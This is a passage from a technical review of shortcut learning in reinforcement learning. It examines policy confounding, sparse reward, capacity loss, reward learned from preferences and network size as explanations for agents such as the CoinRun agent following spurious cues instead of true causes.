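| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The plain values are 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. When these are the weights, each successful arrival makes "move right at location 6" more probable by the full amount, no matter how familiar such arrivals have become, and an arrival without the key changes nothing. When the advantage is the weight, an arrival without the key makes moving right less probable, and under the random policy it counts more than twice as much as a successful arrival.

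The factor $1-P$, to which Suau attributes the effect, explains only part of it by his own figures. Between the first row and the last, the advantage of moving right with the key falls about fiftyfold, while $1-P$ falls only about sixfold, from 0.58 to 0.10. The rest of the decline comes from the other factor, $Q-\tilde Q$. A competent agent that has the key loses very little by taking one step to the left, so moving right is hardly better.

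The advantage probably helps mainly because the familiar cases nearly stop changing the network, so what the agent learned about the key while it was still exploring survives. The same fading of the learning signal causes gradient starvation, but here it protects a feature that the network already uses. Giving more weight to rare cases is probably not the main reason the advantage helps. In the last row, an agent at location 6 lacks the key about once in a thousand visits, and a batch in these experiments contains 32 steps, so most batches contain no such case.

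Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, in all three mazes, with ten runs each. Agents that used the advantage did well in both the original and the altered mazes, while agents that used plain values did badly in the altered ones. In the T-maze, the agent trained on plain values ended up ignoring the signal everywhere except at the start, but the agent trained on the advantage responded to it throughout the maze. The advantage-trained agent also kept using a variety of routes, which makes it harder to tell why it succeeded, because varied routes weaken the correlation between location and signal.

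### Normalization and batch size

These results seem to contradict the earlier ones, in which PPO used the advantage and failed. Suau hypothesizes that the difference comes from a detail of most PPO implementations. Before each update, they normalize the advantages in the batch by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. If every advantage in a batch is tiny because the agent is doing everything as usual, dividing by an equally tiny spread makes them large again. The familiar cases then have as much influence on the network as they did early in training.

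He tested this by training PPO with and without normalization. In the altered Key2Door, agents trained with normalization did badly and those trained without it did well.

Normalization also weakens the argument about gradient starvation in agents. Dividing by the spread of the advantages replaces the factor $p(1-p)$ in the two-action example with its square root. When the agent picks the right action 99% of the time, the signal is then about 0.1 instead of 0.01. A PPO agent with the usual settings should therefore have less gradient starvation than that example implies, but it would also be more exposed to policy confounding.

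Another option is to use larger batches, which are more likely to contain exceptions. They improved the results of agents trained on plain values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-maze. Suau notes that some environments might need much larger batches, and sees no good reason not to use the advantage instead.

The formula assumes that $Q$ comes at least partly from returns the agent actually experienced, as in PPO. In practice, a network may instead estimate $Q$ entirely from the same limited representation, and then the formula no longer holds in this form. Suau doesn't claim that the advantage guarantees a representation based on true causes, and he draws no conclusions about complex environments.

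### When an outside cause creates the correlation

In all of these mazes, a change in the agent's behaviour would break the correlation. Other correlations have a common cause that the agent neither sees nor influences. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. Traffic is heavier in daylight than after dark, but brightness doesn't cause traffic. Both depend on the sun and people's daily routines, which the car doesn't observe. If the car has learned to expect empty roads at night, it may fail when a special event fills them.

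Their experiments used eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks with built-in correlations of this kind, such as between daylight and the number of vehicles or between the positions of a door and its handle. These correlations no longer held in the tests. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that, like DQN, learns from stored experience. With its reward in the training conditions scaled to 1, SAC scored 0.56 in the altered daylight task, 0.08 in the altered door task, and between 0.13 and 0.81 in the other six.

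So off-policy learning didn't prevent the problem here. In the T-maze, stored experience helped because the agent had encountered the exceptions under its earlier policies. If the roads are always empty at night during training, the agent never encounters a busy night under any policy, so the buffer contains nothing useful. Adding random noise to the states during training didn't solve the problem either. Two versions of SAC trained this way did about as badly as SAC itself in the door task, and considerably worse in one driving task.

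Ding and colleagues therefore generated data that breaks the correlation. Their method takes a recorded state and replaces one variable with its value from another record, chosen to differ as much as possible in that variable and as little as possible in all the others. For the car, this might produce a dark road full of vehicles. A learned model predicts the reward and the next state for the new combination, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered data. This raised the score to 0.99 in the daylight task and 0.61 in the door task, with little or no loss under the original conditions. The method worked well when 20% to 70% of the data was altered, but altering only 1% had no effect on robustness.

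The method can also break real connections, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it only on states made up of a few meaningful variables. Replacing one input in an image changes only one pixel, which isn't enough to change the scene from day to night.

CoinRun is like the self-driving car in this respect. The policy doesn't confound the feature "at the right-hand end", by the definition above, because the training levels put the coin there whatever the agent does. So more exploration, a larger buffer or unnormalized advantages would probably not have taught the agent to seek the coin.

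### Evidence from larger environments

Suau and colleagues designed their three mazes to make policy confounding visible, and they chose the input variables themselves. In Key2Door, an agent can ignore the key by ignoring one input. An agent that plays from pixels would first have to extract the key from the picture, and the shapes or colours on the screen might make this harder or easier. Suau and colleagues explicitly leave open how often policy confounding occurs in such agents.

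They do interpret some earlier findings as examples of it, including the Sonic timer. Another example comes from Machado and colleagues' 2018 review of the Atari games that researchers use as a standard test. These games were fully deterministic, so an agent could score highly by memorizing a good sequence of actions and repeating it without looking at the screen. As long as the agent repeats the sequence, its previous actions determine the current state.

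The Pong agents of Hüyük and colleagues that relied on a frame counter also fit this interpretation, because their shortcut depended on a fixed way of playing.

The third example comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots and other moving bodies. Lan and colleagues (2023) found that well-trained agents there did badly when they started from states outside their own usual behaviour. Suau and colleagues suspect that such agents overfit to unnatural postures that would never occur under other policies. This evidence doesn't come from games played from images, and a simpler explanation is that an agent that has never been in a certain posture may not have learned how to move from there, whether or not it relies on a false cue. The maze experiments rule this out because those agents had once been able to cope, but the starting-state test as described doesn't.

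Suau and colleagues also hypothesise that policy confounding contributes to the lasting harm from early training that Nikishin and colleagues observed. An agent that trains heavily on data from one random policy might learn correlations peculiar to that policy and have trouble abandoning them. There is also evidence for a competing explanation, in which the harm has measurable causes inside the network.

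## Fifth explanation: the reward says too little

In the mazes of Suau and colleagues, the agent received a short list of numbers that described its situation. An agent that plays from images must also learn to see, and in CoinRun it learns this from one reward per episode. According to the fifth explanation, such a weak signal may train a network to detect something that accompanies reward, but it does little to teach the network to distinguish the coin from everything else on the screen.

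Researchers call a reward sparse if it comes rarely, often once at the end of an episode, and dense if it comes at nearly every step. Most of the evidence below comes from reinforcement learning agents, but very few of the studies measured which feature an agent relied on.

### How little one reward contains

A CoinRun agent that finishes a level in 200 steps has seen 200 pictures of 12,288 numbers each and received one reward. Whether it got the coin gives at most one bit of information on average. Once the agent succeeds 98% of the time, the average falls to 0.14 bits, because success is expected. The timing of the reward adds a little. A classifier that trains on 200 pictures in ten equally common categories gets 3.3 bits from each label, or about 660 in total.

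On the other 199 steps, the training signal comes from the agent's own value function. Suppose the coin gives a reward of 10, and the value function gives 8 to ordinary pictures and 9.9 to pictures in which the end wall is visible. The step that brings the wall into view then produces a signal of 0.999 × 9.9 − 8 = 1.89. Touching the coin produces a signal of only 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, about one nineteenth as large, because the value function already predicted almost all of the reward.

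Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?*, give a theoretical lower bound for problems whose rewards have no structure to exploit: the number of samples an agent needs to recover the rewards grows at least in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. If every possible picture is a state, that number is enormous. Real games do have structure, but a network can exploit it only by treating some pictures as alike, and which ones depends on the biases described in the first explanation.

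### Training the visual system from reward alone

Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, measured how much worse an agent performs when it has to learn to interpret images from reward. They trained soft actor-critic on six simulated control tasks with ten random seeds each. One version of the agent received the exact positions and speeds of the robot's parts. The other received three consecutive 84-by-84-pixel images and had to learn an encoder, the layers that turn images into a representation. The encoder made up more than 90% of the agent's parameters.

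| Task | Reward | Score from pictures | Score from exact state | Pictures as a share of exact state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | dense | 33 | 974 | 3% |
| Reaching arm | sparse | 121 | 953 | 13% |
| Running cheetah | dense | 366 | 836 | 44% |
| Catching a ball in a cup | sparse | 593 | 981 | 60% |
| Spinning an object with a finger | listed as dense/sparse | 645 | 945 | 68% |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | dense | 758 | 860 | 88% |

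The agent did worse from pictures in all six tasks, but the size of the drop doesn't track how often the agent is rewarded. The worst result by far is on a task with dense reward. Six tasks that differ in many other ways can't settle much, but the results are evidence against rare rewards being the only cause. Yarats and colleagues call the reward signal scarce, and even a reward at every step is scarce relative to the size of the encoder.

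They then added a decoder, a network that has to rebuild the picture from the encoder's 50 output numbers, and trained the encoder on the rebuilding error as well. With the same rewards as before, the agent now matched the leading methods, which learn a model of the environment. An objective used alongside reward in this way is called auxiliary. If reward had been enough to train the encoder, adding an auxiliary objective that contains no information about reward should have made little difference.

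Their last test is the most relevant to cues. They trained agents with and without the decoder on the cheetah task, froze both encoders, and tried to recover the cheetah's exact state from each encoder's output with a linear formula. This was easy for the agent with the decoder and much harder for the one trained on reward alone. A coin's position could well be hard to recover from a reward-only encoder too, and a policy can hardly depend on that position if the encoder doesn't represent it in a usable form.

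But reconstructing the image doesn't favour the true cause. The error is a sum over all pixels, so a large background counts for more than a small coin, and the wall becomes at least as easy to use as the coin. *Work in Progress* (2020) suggests that auxiliary tasks may help when reward is sparse because they provide denser gradients, but it also notes that they have hindered some agents and that which ones should help is not well understood.

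More recent evidence suggests that harmful features survive such training. Sun, Chen and colleagues (*DR2*, 2026) took agents trained on the finger task with three existing methods, which used auxiliary objectives or random changes to the pictures. At test time they set random parts of each agent's representation to zero, and in many cases the agent then scored higher. Some gains will be luck because the researchers tried many random choices. They also did not identify what the harmful parts represented, so those parts may or may not have been correlated cues.

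### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Without any reward, an agent may stop learning features altogether. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, write the value function as $V = \Phi w$, where $\Phi$ holds the features of every state and $w$ the weights of the last layer. If both learn from the same error, the features change according to

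$$\partial_t \Phi = \alpha\,(R + \gamma P \Phi w - \Phi w)\,w^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $R$ the average reward in each state, and $P$ the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the current policy. When the agent has found almost no reward, the correct prediction is close to zero everywhere, and the network can achieve it by shrinking $w$ to almost nothing. Since $w$ multiplies the whole update, the features then stop changing too.

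Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the consequences. By capacity loss they mean that a network gradually loses the ability to fit new targets quickly. They also proved that without reward the features shrink to zero in an idealised network, which makes a very large number of separate value predictions with fixed last-layer weights. In their solution, a feature pattern that belongs to an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $P$ shrinks as

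$$e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda)t}.$$

A pattern with the same value in every state has $\lambda = 1$. One that changes slowly as the agent moves has $\lambda$ somewhat below 1, and one that changes unpredictably from step to step has $\lambda$ near 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $t = 10$, the constant pattern keeps 90% of its size, one with $\lambda = 0.9$ keeps 34%, and one with $\lambda = 0$ keeps less than 0.01%. So the network loses most of the distinctions between states well before its features vanish.

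To check this in real agents, Lyle and colleagues measured feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the last hidden layer's output varies across states. They ran each agent three times on each Atari game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where reward is sparse, feature rank fell, and for one type of agent it collapsed. In Pong, where reward is dense, it showed no consistent decline. Their remedy trains ten extra outputs to stay close to scaled-up copies of their starting values, so that the network can't discard its early features. With this remedy, a simple variant of DQN that had never scored in Montezuma's Revenge overtook Rainbow, a much more elaborate agent, in the last 40 million frames of training. It still explored only by taking occasional random actions.

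Sparse reward isn't the only cause of capacity loss, though. The ability to fit random new targets also declined modestly in games with dense reward. The remedy also slowed learning in some games.

More importantly, capacity loss explains why some agents learn nothing, but not why others learn the wrong thing. An agent whose representation has collapsed can't distinguish one screen from another, so it can't follow either a wall or a coin. The CoinRun agents found reward regularly and learned to get past monsters and saws, so their representations had clearly not collapsed.

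### A value function that fits single levels

If the only reward comes at the end, the discount makes the value of a situation depend mainly on how many steps are left. Two levels can look alike at the start and have the same best first move, even though one may be ten times as long. A value function can then predict both returns correctly only if it distinguishes the individual levels, for example by their backgrounds.

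In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) used two levels of the Procgen game Ninja to argue that estimating the value takes more information than choosing the action, so a network that does both will contain features that identify levels, and the policy can come to depend on them. They gave the policy and the value function separate networks and added a training term that pushes the policy's representation to ignore irrelevant properties of the level. They reported better results on new Procgen levels than earlier methods achieved.

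This problem would remain with a dense reward. If the agent earned a reward for every step to the right, the value of the first picture would be the sum of the rewards for all the steps still to come, which also depends on the length of the level.

### Rare reward and uninformative reward

"Too little" can mean that reward is rare, which makes learning slow and noisy. It can also mean that reward is the same whether the agent follows the cue or the cause, which is the third explanation. Discussions of sparse reward often merge the two, but more frequent reward can fix only the first.

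Suppose CoinRun gave a small reward for every step that brought the character closer to the coin. A 200-step level would then produce up to 200 rewards instead of one. But the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a step towards the coin is a step to the right, and an agent that runs right gets exactly as much reward as one that seeks the coin. If the coin could be anywhere, even a single reward at the end would distinguish the two agents, because one that only ran right would miss the coin in many levels and get no reward for them.

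| | Coin always at the right end | Coin in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only for touching the coin | The two rules earn the same | The rules earn different rewards at the end of some episodes |
| Reward for every step towards the coin | The two rules earn the same | The rules earn different rewards at many steps |

Frequent reward can even strengthen a cue. In Sonic, the agent earned reward for moving right, and this steady reward made the timer informative.

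The closest thing to a direct test uses an agent that works with text instead of images. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running Python code. The model got a reward only if its final answer was correct. In each training run, all the factual questions carried an irrelevant cue, such as a label that looked like an entry in a web index. The researchers then attached the cue to maths problems. On one set of school-level problems, the search rate was 40.1% with the web-index label and 0.9% without it.

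Reward for the final answer did little to discourage these searches, because a model can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 0.5 for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. The difference between problems with and without the cue fell to about zero.

The improvement can't be credited to denser reward alone, because the penalty changed the content of the reward as well as its frequency. It depended on whether the question needed the tool, which is the true cause. It is also unclear how the penalty worked. In training, the cue appeared only on factual questions, so the penalty could separate the cue from the need for a search only when the judge decided that a question with the cue didn't require one. The model may have just learned to search less, since its search rate on maths problems without the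 cue also fell to about zero. Each condition had only one random seed.

Another of their results suggests that a weak signal doesn't in itself produce shortcuts. During training, the model's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths problems. When the researchers put code-like cues on the maths problems instead, the model didn't learn to run code whenever it saw them, although the correlation was just as strong. The model therefore learned neither the task nor the shortcut on the maths problems. The meaning of the cue also mattered, because code-like cues on the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points.

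### Rewards learned from human preferences

Sometimes nobody can write down a suitable reward, and a network has to learn it from people's judgments. A person compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one. The usual model of this choice is

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}},$$

where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the predicted rewards added up over all steps of each attempt. If the totals are 1 and 3, the model predicts that the person will pick the second attempt 88% of the time. One comparison therefore gives at most one bit about two whole attempts, and nothing in it shows which step or feature made the difference.

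Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with three simulated robots. The inputs were lists of measurements, not images. A program generated the preferences from a known true reward, so the researchers could check what the network had learned. After 52,326 comparisons per task, they trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true one, with three seeds each:

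| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward used the signed difference. The two agree in front of the face, and almost all the attempts in the data approached from the front. The true reward is equally low two centimetres in front of the mouth and two centimetres behind it, but the learned reward is higher behind the mouth than at it. So the agent moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. The data had enough comparisons, but hardly any of them included a spoon behind the mouth.

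Tien and colleagues also found that irrelevant features made the learned reward worse. In the reaching task, joint speed isn't part of the true reward, but it was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. The more irrelevant measurements the network received, the worse the agent did. Removing irrelevant measurements didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which is also part of the true cause.

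The agents' performance also dropped sharply when the preferences were noisy. The researchers simulated people who sometimes choose at random, give more weight to the end of an attempt, skip pairs in which both attempts are bad, or pick the wrong attempt 10% of the time. Accuracy on test comparisons stayed high, and with two of these kinds of noise it was at least as high as without any. This is some evidence that a poorer signal can lead a network to learn worse features, not just to learn more slowly, although the evidence concerns the network that learns the reward and not the agent.

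The third problem was missing information. When the network couldn't observe the food, the feeding agent's success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The agent brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so the view was enough to act well but not to learn what counted as success.

In these tasks the reward is wrong, and the agent pursues it successfully into situations that the comparisons never covered. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong rule from it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the first failure reward confusion and treats it as the same reliance on spurious correlations, arising during reward learning. An agent could have both problems at once.

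### An experiment that would isolate reward density

Testing whether rare reward itself favours shortcuts requires changing how often reward comes without changing what it depends on. A simple way to do this in CoinRun would be to reward only one in ten successful episodes, chosen at random, and make the reward ten times as large. Every policy would earn the same average reward as before, but a success that used to bring exactly 10 would bring either 100 or nothing, with a standard deviation of 30.

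Making the reward denser without changing its content is harder. A well-known method adds $\gamma\,\Psi(s_{t+1}) - \Psi(s_t)$ to the reward at every step, where $\Psi$ is any score for states that equals zero at the end of the episode. Over a whole episode, the discounted additions sum to $-\Psi(s_0)$, which doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. But if $\Psi$ measures closeness to the coin, the extra reward also distinguishes the coin from the right-hand end whenever the two are in different places, so the reward's content changes too.

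The experiment would need some training levels with the coin elsewhere, because otherwise both rules would earn the same reward, however often it was given. It should also compare agents at the same training score rather than after the same number of steps, or slow learning could be mistaken for a preference for the cue. If the agents with the rarer reward then missed more coins in new levels, rarity would make agents more likely to learn the shortcut, whereas if they missed equally many, rarity would only delay learning.

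None of the experiments described above does this, and no published experiment seems to. Lyle and colleagues came close with a version of Pong in which the agent no longer lost points when its opponent scored. In one run, that agent made progress only after its representation had recovered from a collapse. But they compared scores and feature rank, and the game contained no planted cue the agent could have followed instead of the ball.

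## Does a larger network help or hurt?

Each explanation implies a different effect of a larger network. If an agent runs past the coin because the coin is hard to detect, more capacity might help it learn to detect the coin, although the widest networks that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained still relied on the simple feature. If one reward per episode is too little to train the layers that process the picture, adding parameters should make the problem worse. If several rules fit the training levels, a larger network can represent even more of them, so the result depends on which one training tends to produce.

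The experimental results also seem to conflict. Larger networks made agents depend less on irrelevant parts of the picture, but larger or deeper image classifiers relied more on shortcuts. Most of these experiments used overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit their training data.

### Why training prefers small weights

A network with spare parameters can fit its training data equally well in many ways. Implicit regularization is a bias toward some of these solutions that comes from the architecture and the optimizer, not from a penalty added to the loss. Song and colleagues introduce the idea with least-squares regression.

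A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Its loss is $\lVert Y - Xw\rVert^2$, where each row of $X$ holds the inputs of one training example, $Y$ holds the targets and $w$ the weights. If there are more inputs than examples, many choices of $w$ usually make the loss zero. Gradient descent always changes $w$ by a weighted sum of the rows of $X$. If $w$ starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of the training examples, and only one perfect solution has this form (as long as no example is a combination of the others):

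$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} Y.$$

It is also the perfect solution with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Take the wall and the coin again, with inputs of 3 and 1 and a reward of 10 to predict. These solutions all predict it exactly:

| Solution | Weight on the wall | Weight on the coin | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin only | 0 | 10 | 100 |
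| Wall only | 3.33 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 3 | 1 | 10 |

A strong input needs only a small weight, so a preference for small weights is also a preference for available features. But it can work against a cue that changes between levels. Suppose that there are ten training levels, that every input has a strength of 1, and that the target is 1:

| Cue | Sum of squares, true cause only | Sum of squares, cue only | Weight that gradient descent gives the true cause |
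|---|---|---|---|
| A different one in each level | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| The same one in every level | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Relying on ten different cues takes ten weights, while relying on the true cause takes only one. If the cue is the same everywhere, it also takes only one weight, so the preference for small weights doesn't favor the cause over the cue.

### Cues that change between levels

The regression example has one layer of weights. Song and colleagues tested what happens when a policy has more parameters than that, using the linear control problem described earlier, in which some inputs are the same in all levels and others are specific to a level. They replaced the policy's single matrix $K$ with a product of several:

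$$K = K_0 K_1 \cdots K_j$$

A policy that multiplies several matrices together can only do what a single matrix can, because their product is also a matrix. Yet the generalization gap shrank when Song and colleagues added layers to such a policy, and also when they widened the middle of a two-layer policy. The norm of the product shrank as well. They concluded that gradient descent on an overparameterized policy favours a simpler one.

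A small calculation suggests how an extra layer could matter. Let the policy have one output and weights $w = ab$, where $b$ is a list of weights and $a$ a single number that multiplies the result. If a one-layer policy would move in the direction $g$, the two-layer policy moves in the direction

$$a^2 g + (b\cdot g)\,b.$$

The second term strengthens whatever the weights already do. Inputs that all levels share probably gain most from it, because they push the weights the same way in every level. A cue that holds in every level would gain most for the same reason.

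Part of the benefit of depth may simply come from smaller starting weights. Song and colleagues started every layer as an orthogonal matrix scaled by 0.5, so each added layer halved the starting size of the whole policy. In their one-step problem, larger starting weights greatly increased the cost on new levels. This can't explain the benefit of width, because widening the middle layer doesn't shrink the starting policy in the same way.

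The results were more mixed for PPO agents on simulated control tasks. More layers helped an agent with tanh units balance a pole on new levels, and wider layers helped an agent with ReLU units in a swimming task. But stacking tanh layers could weaken the gradients so much that the agent did badly even in training. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made deeper ReLU networks more stable and improved their results on new levels.

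To test convolutional networks, Song and colleagues turned the state of each task into an artificial 84-by-84-pixel picture, with the shared inputs in one half and the level-specific inputs in the other. They compared three networks that earlier work had ranked by performance on new CoinRun levels. NatureCNN was the worst, IMPALA was better, and IMPALA-LARGE, which has more residual blocks, was the best. The ranking was the same on the artificial pictures, so it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to game graphics.

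They then showed the networks only the level-specific half. No general rule exists in this case, and an agent can succeed only by memorizing each level:

| Network | Parameters | Memorized | Failed to memorize |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 levels | 50 levels |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 levels | 5 levels |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | none | 2 levels |

The network with the most parameters memorized the least. A network that has trouble memorizing the scenery of individual levels has to earn its reward from what the levels share. However, NatureCNN and IMPALA differ in size by less than 4%, so the large difference in their results must come from the architecture, presumably IMPALA's depth and residual connections.

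The evidence from CoinRun is weaker. Song and colleagues shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and fed them to fully connected networks, and the overparameterized networks scored better. But these agents trained on unlimited levels, so the result may only mean that larger networks learned the game better. They also trained well-known image classification networks on 100 levels, and most reached the full training score of 10. On new levels, AlexNet scored about 3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 scored 6.5. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5 and 5.5, so tripling the depth made no difference. The coin stayed at the right-hand end in all of these tests, so an agent could have earned its score by running right.

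### Cues that usually hold

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for classifiers in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). They used the celebrity portraits, where hair colour correlates with gender, and the birds, where the type of bird correlates with the background. A small share of the pictures in each collection breaks the pattern. They reweighted the training examples so that each group of pictures counted equally, and measured the error on the group where the classifier did worst.

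| Data | Worst-group error of the best small model | Worst-group error of models that fit all training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits | 25.6% | more than 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The larger models had a lower average error, so someone who looked only at the average would have thought them better.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples a model has to memorize. In their artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. The shortcut and the true cause each appear in 100 noisy inputs. Averaging the shortcut's inputs reveals it almost without error, but the true cause's inputs are so much noisier that their average gives the right answer only about 84% of the time. A model that follows the shortcut must therefore memorize the 300 exceptions, while one that follows the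 true cause must memorize roughly 480 examples. Memorizing an example takes extra weight on its particular noise, so the solution with the smallest norm is the one that memorizes the fewest examples.

A proof for a linear model with many noise inputs shows that the squared norm the model needs grows with the number of exceptions to the shortcut if it relies on the shortcut, and with the total number of examples if it relies on the true cause. A small model can't memorize the exceptions, so if it uses the shortcut it gets them wrong, and reweighting makes those errors count for more in training.

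Sagawa and colleagues ran two controls that matter for comparing these results with those of Song and colleagues. When they replaced the shortcut with pure noise, the best model was overparameterized. The same was true when they kept the shortcut but made the exceptions as common as the other examples, so that a model following the shortcut would have had to memorize 1,500 exceptions. Overparameterization hurt only when the shortcut was both common and clear enough.

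The effect of network size also depends on reweighting. Without it, models of every size did badly on the worst group. In large models, reweighting stopped working because giving some examples more weight has little effect on a model that already fits them all. Discarding pictures until all groups were the same size left 3.4% of the portraits, but larger networks then did better than smaller ones, and a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

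An agent normally trains without reweighting because the levels that are exceptions aren't labeled. These results therefore suggest that a larger network would neither remove a shortcut nor make it much worse.

Depth may have a different effect. Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks of various widths and depths on one of the datasets described earlier, in which the shortcut was slightly less predictive than the core feature but far more available. They found that the deeper the network, the more its reliance on the shortcut exceeded that of the optimal classifier, but they drew no conclusion about width. The networks trained on ordinary, unweighted examples, so this result is less likely to be a side effect of the training method. However, they were plain stacks of layers, whereas the deeper networks that did well for Song and colleagues often had residual connections.

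### What a penalty on weights does

Implicit regularization can also increase reliance on a spurious feature, as Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their data, a core feature determines the target up to noise, and a spurious feature is merely correlated with the core feature. They measure reliance by replacing the core feature with one from an unrelated example and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original target. The covariance is zero if the model ignores the spurious feature.

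They begin with ridge regression, which is least-squares regression with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights. Without the penalty, and with more examples than inputs, the model learns no reliance on the spurious feature on average. With a penalty it does. If each feature is a single number with variance 1 and the correlation between them is $\alpha$, their general formula reduces to

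$$C = \frac{\alpha^2\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \alpha^2},$$

where $\tau$ is an effective penalty that rises with $\lambda$. For a correlation of 0.9 it gives:

| Effective penalty $\tau$ | Reliance on the spurious feature $C$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.07 |

A moderate penalty makes it worthwhile to spread the weight over both features, because two small weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. A very large penalty shrinks all weights, including the one on the spurious feature. (Their theorem covers features with many dimensions, so the numbers only illustrate the pattern.)

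Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance on the cue still rises with the penalty. A researcher who tunes a model for its ordinary test score will therefore accept some reliance. This reliance can be larger if the cue is simple, meaning that it varies mostly in a few dominant directions, as backgrounds tend to do.

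They then turn to overparameterized models, using a network with one layer of fixed random weights and one trained layer. They prove that it makes almost the same predictions as ridge regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda.$$

Each feature has $d$ dimensions, and the model has $p$ parameters and is trained on $n$ examples. The ratio $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ measures how nonlinear the units are. The first term stays positive even without an added penalty, so the model behaves as if it had one. With 2,000 examples and 400 dimensions per feature, tanh units give an implicit penalty of about 0.05, and the model clearly relies on the spurious feature. With nearly linear units, the implicit penalty is about 0.005 and the model hardly relies on that feature.

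The number of parameters appears only in the second term, which is zero without an added penalty. Without that penalty, making an overparameterized model larger hardly changes how much it relies on the cue, which agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found without reweighting. The nonlinearity of the units matters more, as it did in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. The theory can't account for their result on depth, because its model has only one trained layer.

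### Does the kind of cue settle the disagreement?

Much of the conflict disappears once one asks how widely the cue holds in training:

| Cue in training | Effect of a larger network | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from level to level | Usually less reliance on it | Linear control, PPO agents |
| Holds for most examples | More reliance with depth, and with size if exceptions count extra | Classifiers |
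| Holds in every level | Probably little effect | Regression example above |

The best evidence for this reading is the control in which Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise. The effect of size reversed, even though the models and training method stayed the same. The results of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also fit reasonably well, since their simple feature usually predicted the label and networks of every size relied on it.

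Still, the agent and classifier results are hard to compare directly. The networks with the best results on new levels differed from the others in architecture as well as size, and most of the classifier experiments tested fully connected or fixed random layers. The norm argument also depends on a model fitting a fixed training set exactly, whereas an agent's data keeps changing and PPO discards each batch after a few updates. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean training agents of several sizes on pictures that contain both a level-specific cue and a cue that usually holds, and then breaking each cue separately.

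In CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, so there are no exceptions to memorize and no variation in scenery that would make the shortcut a disadvantage. By this account, a larger network should not make the agent seek the coin. If depth increases the preference for available features in agents as it does in classifiers, a deeper network might even make the agent less likely to seek it.

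### Larger networks in deep reinforcement learning

A larger network can also fail to help for reasons unrelated to cues. Larger networks often lower performance in deep reinforcement learning because training becomes unstable, according to *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues list several known causes in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026). One is implicit under-parameterization, which Kumar and others described in 2021. The rank of a value network's features collapses, so the network behaves like a much smaller one despite having plenty of parameters. Lyle and colleagues measured a closely related loss of feature rank in games with sparse reward.

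Changing the architecture first can make scaling work. In 2024, Lee and others introduced SimBa, which adds residual blocks to the fully connected networks of agents that don't take images as input. They named it for simplicity bias, which they treat as an advantage. But better return on the training task doesn't show which features the agent uses, so tests on new levels are more informative here.

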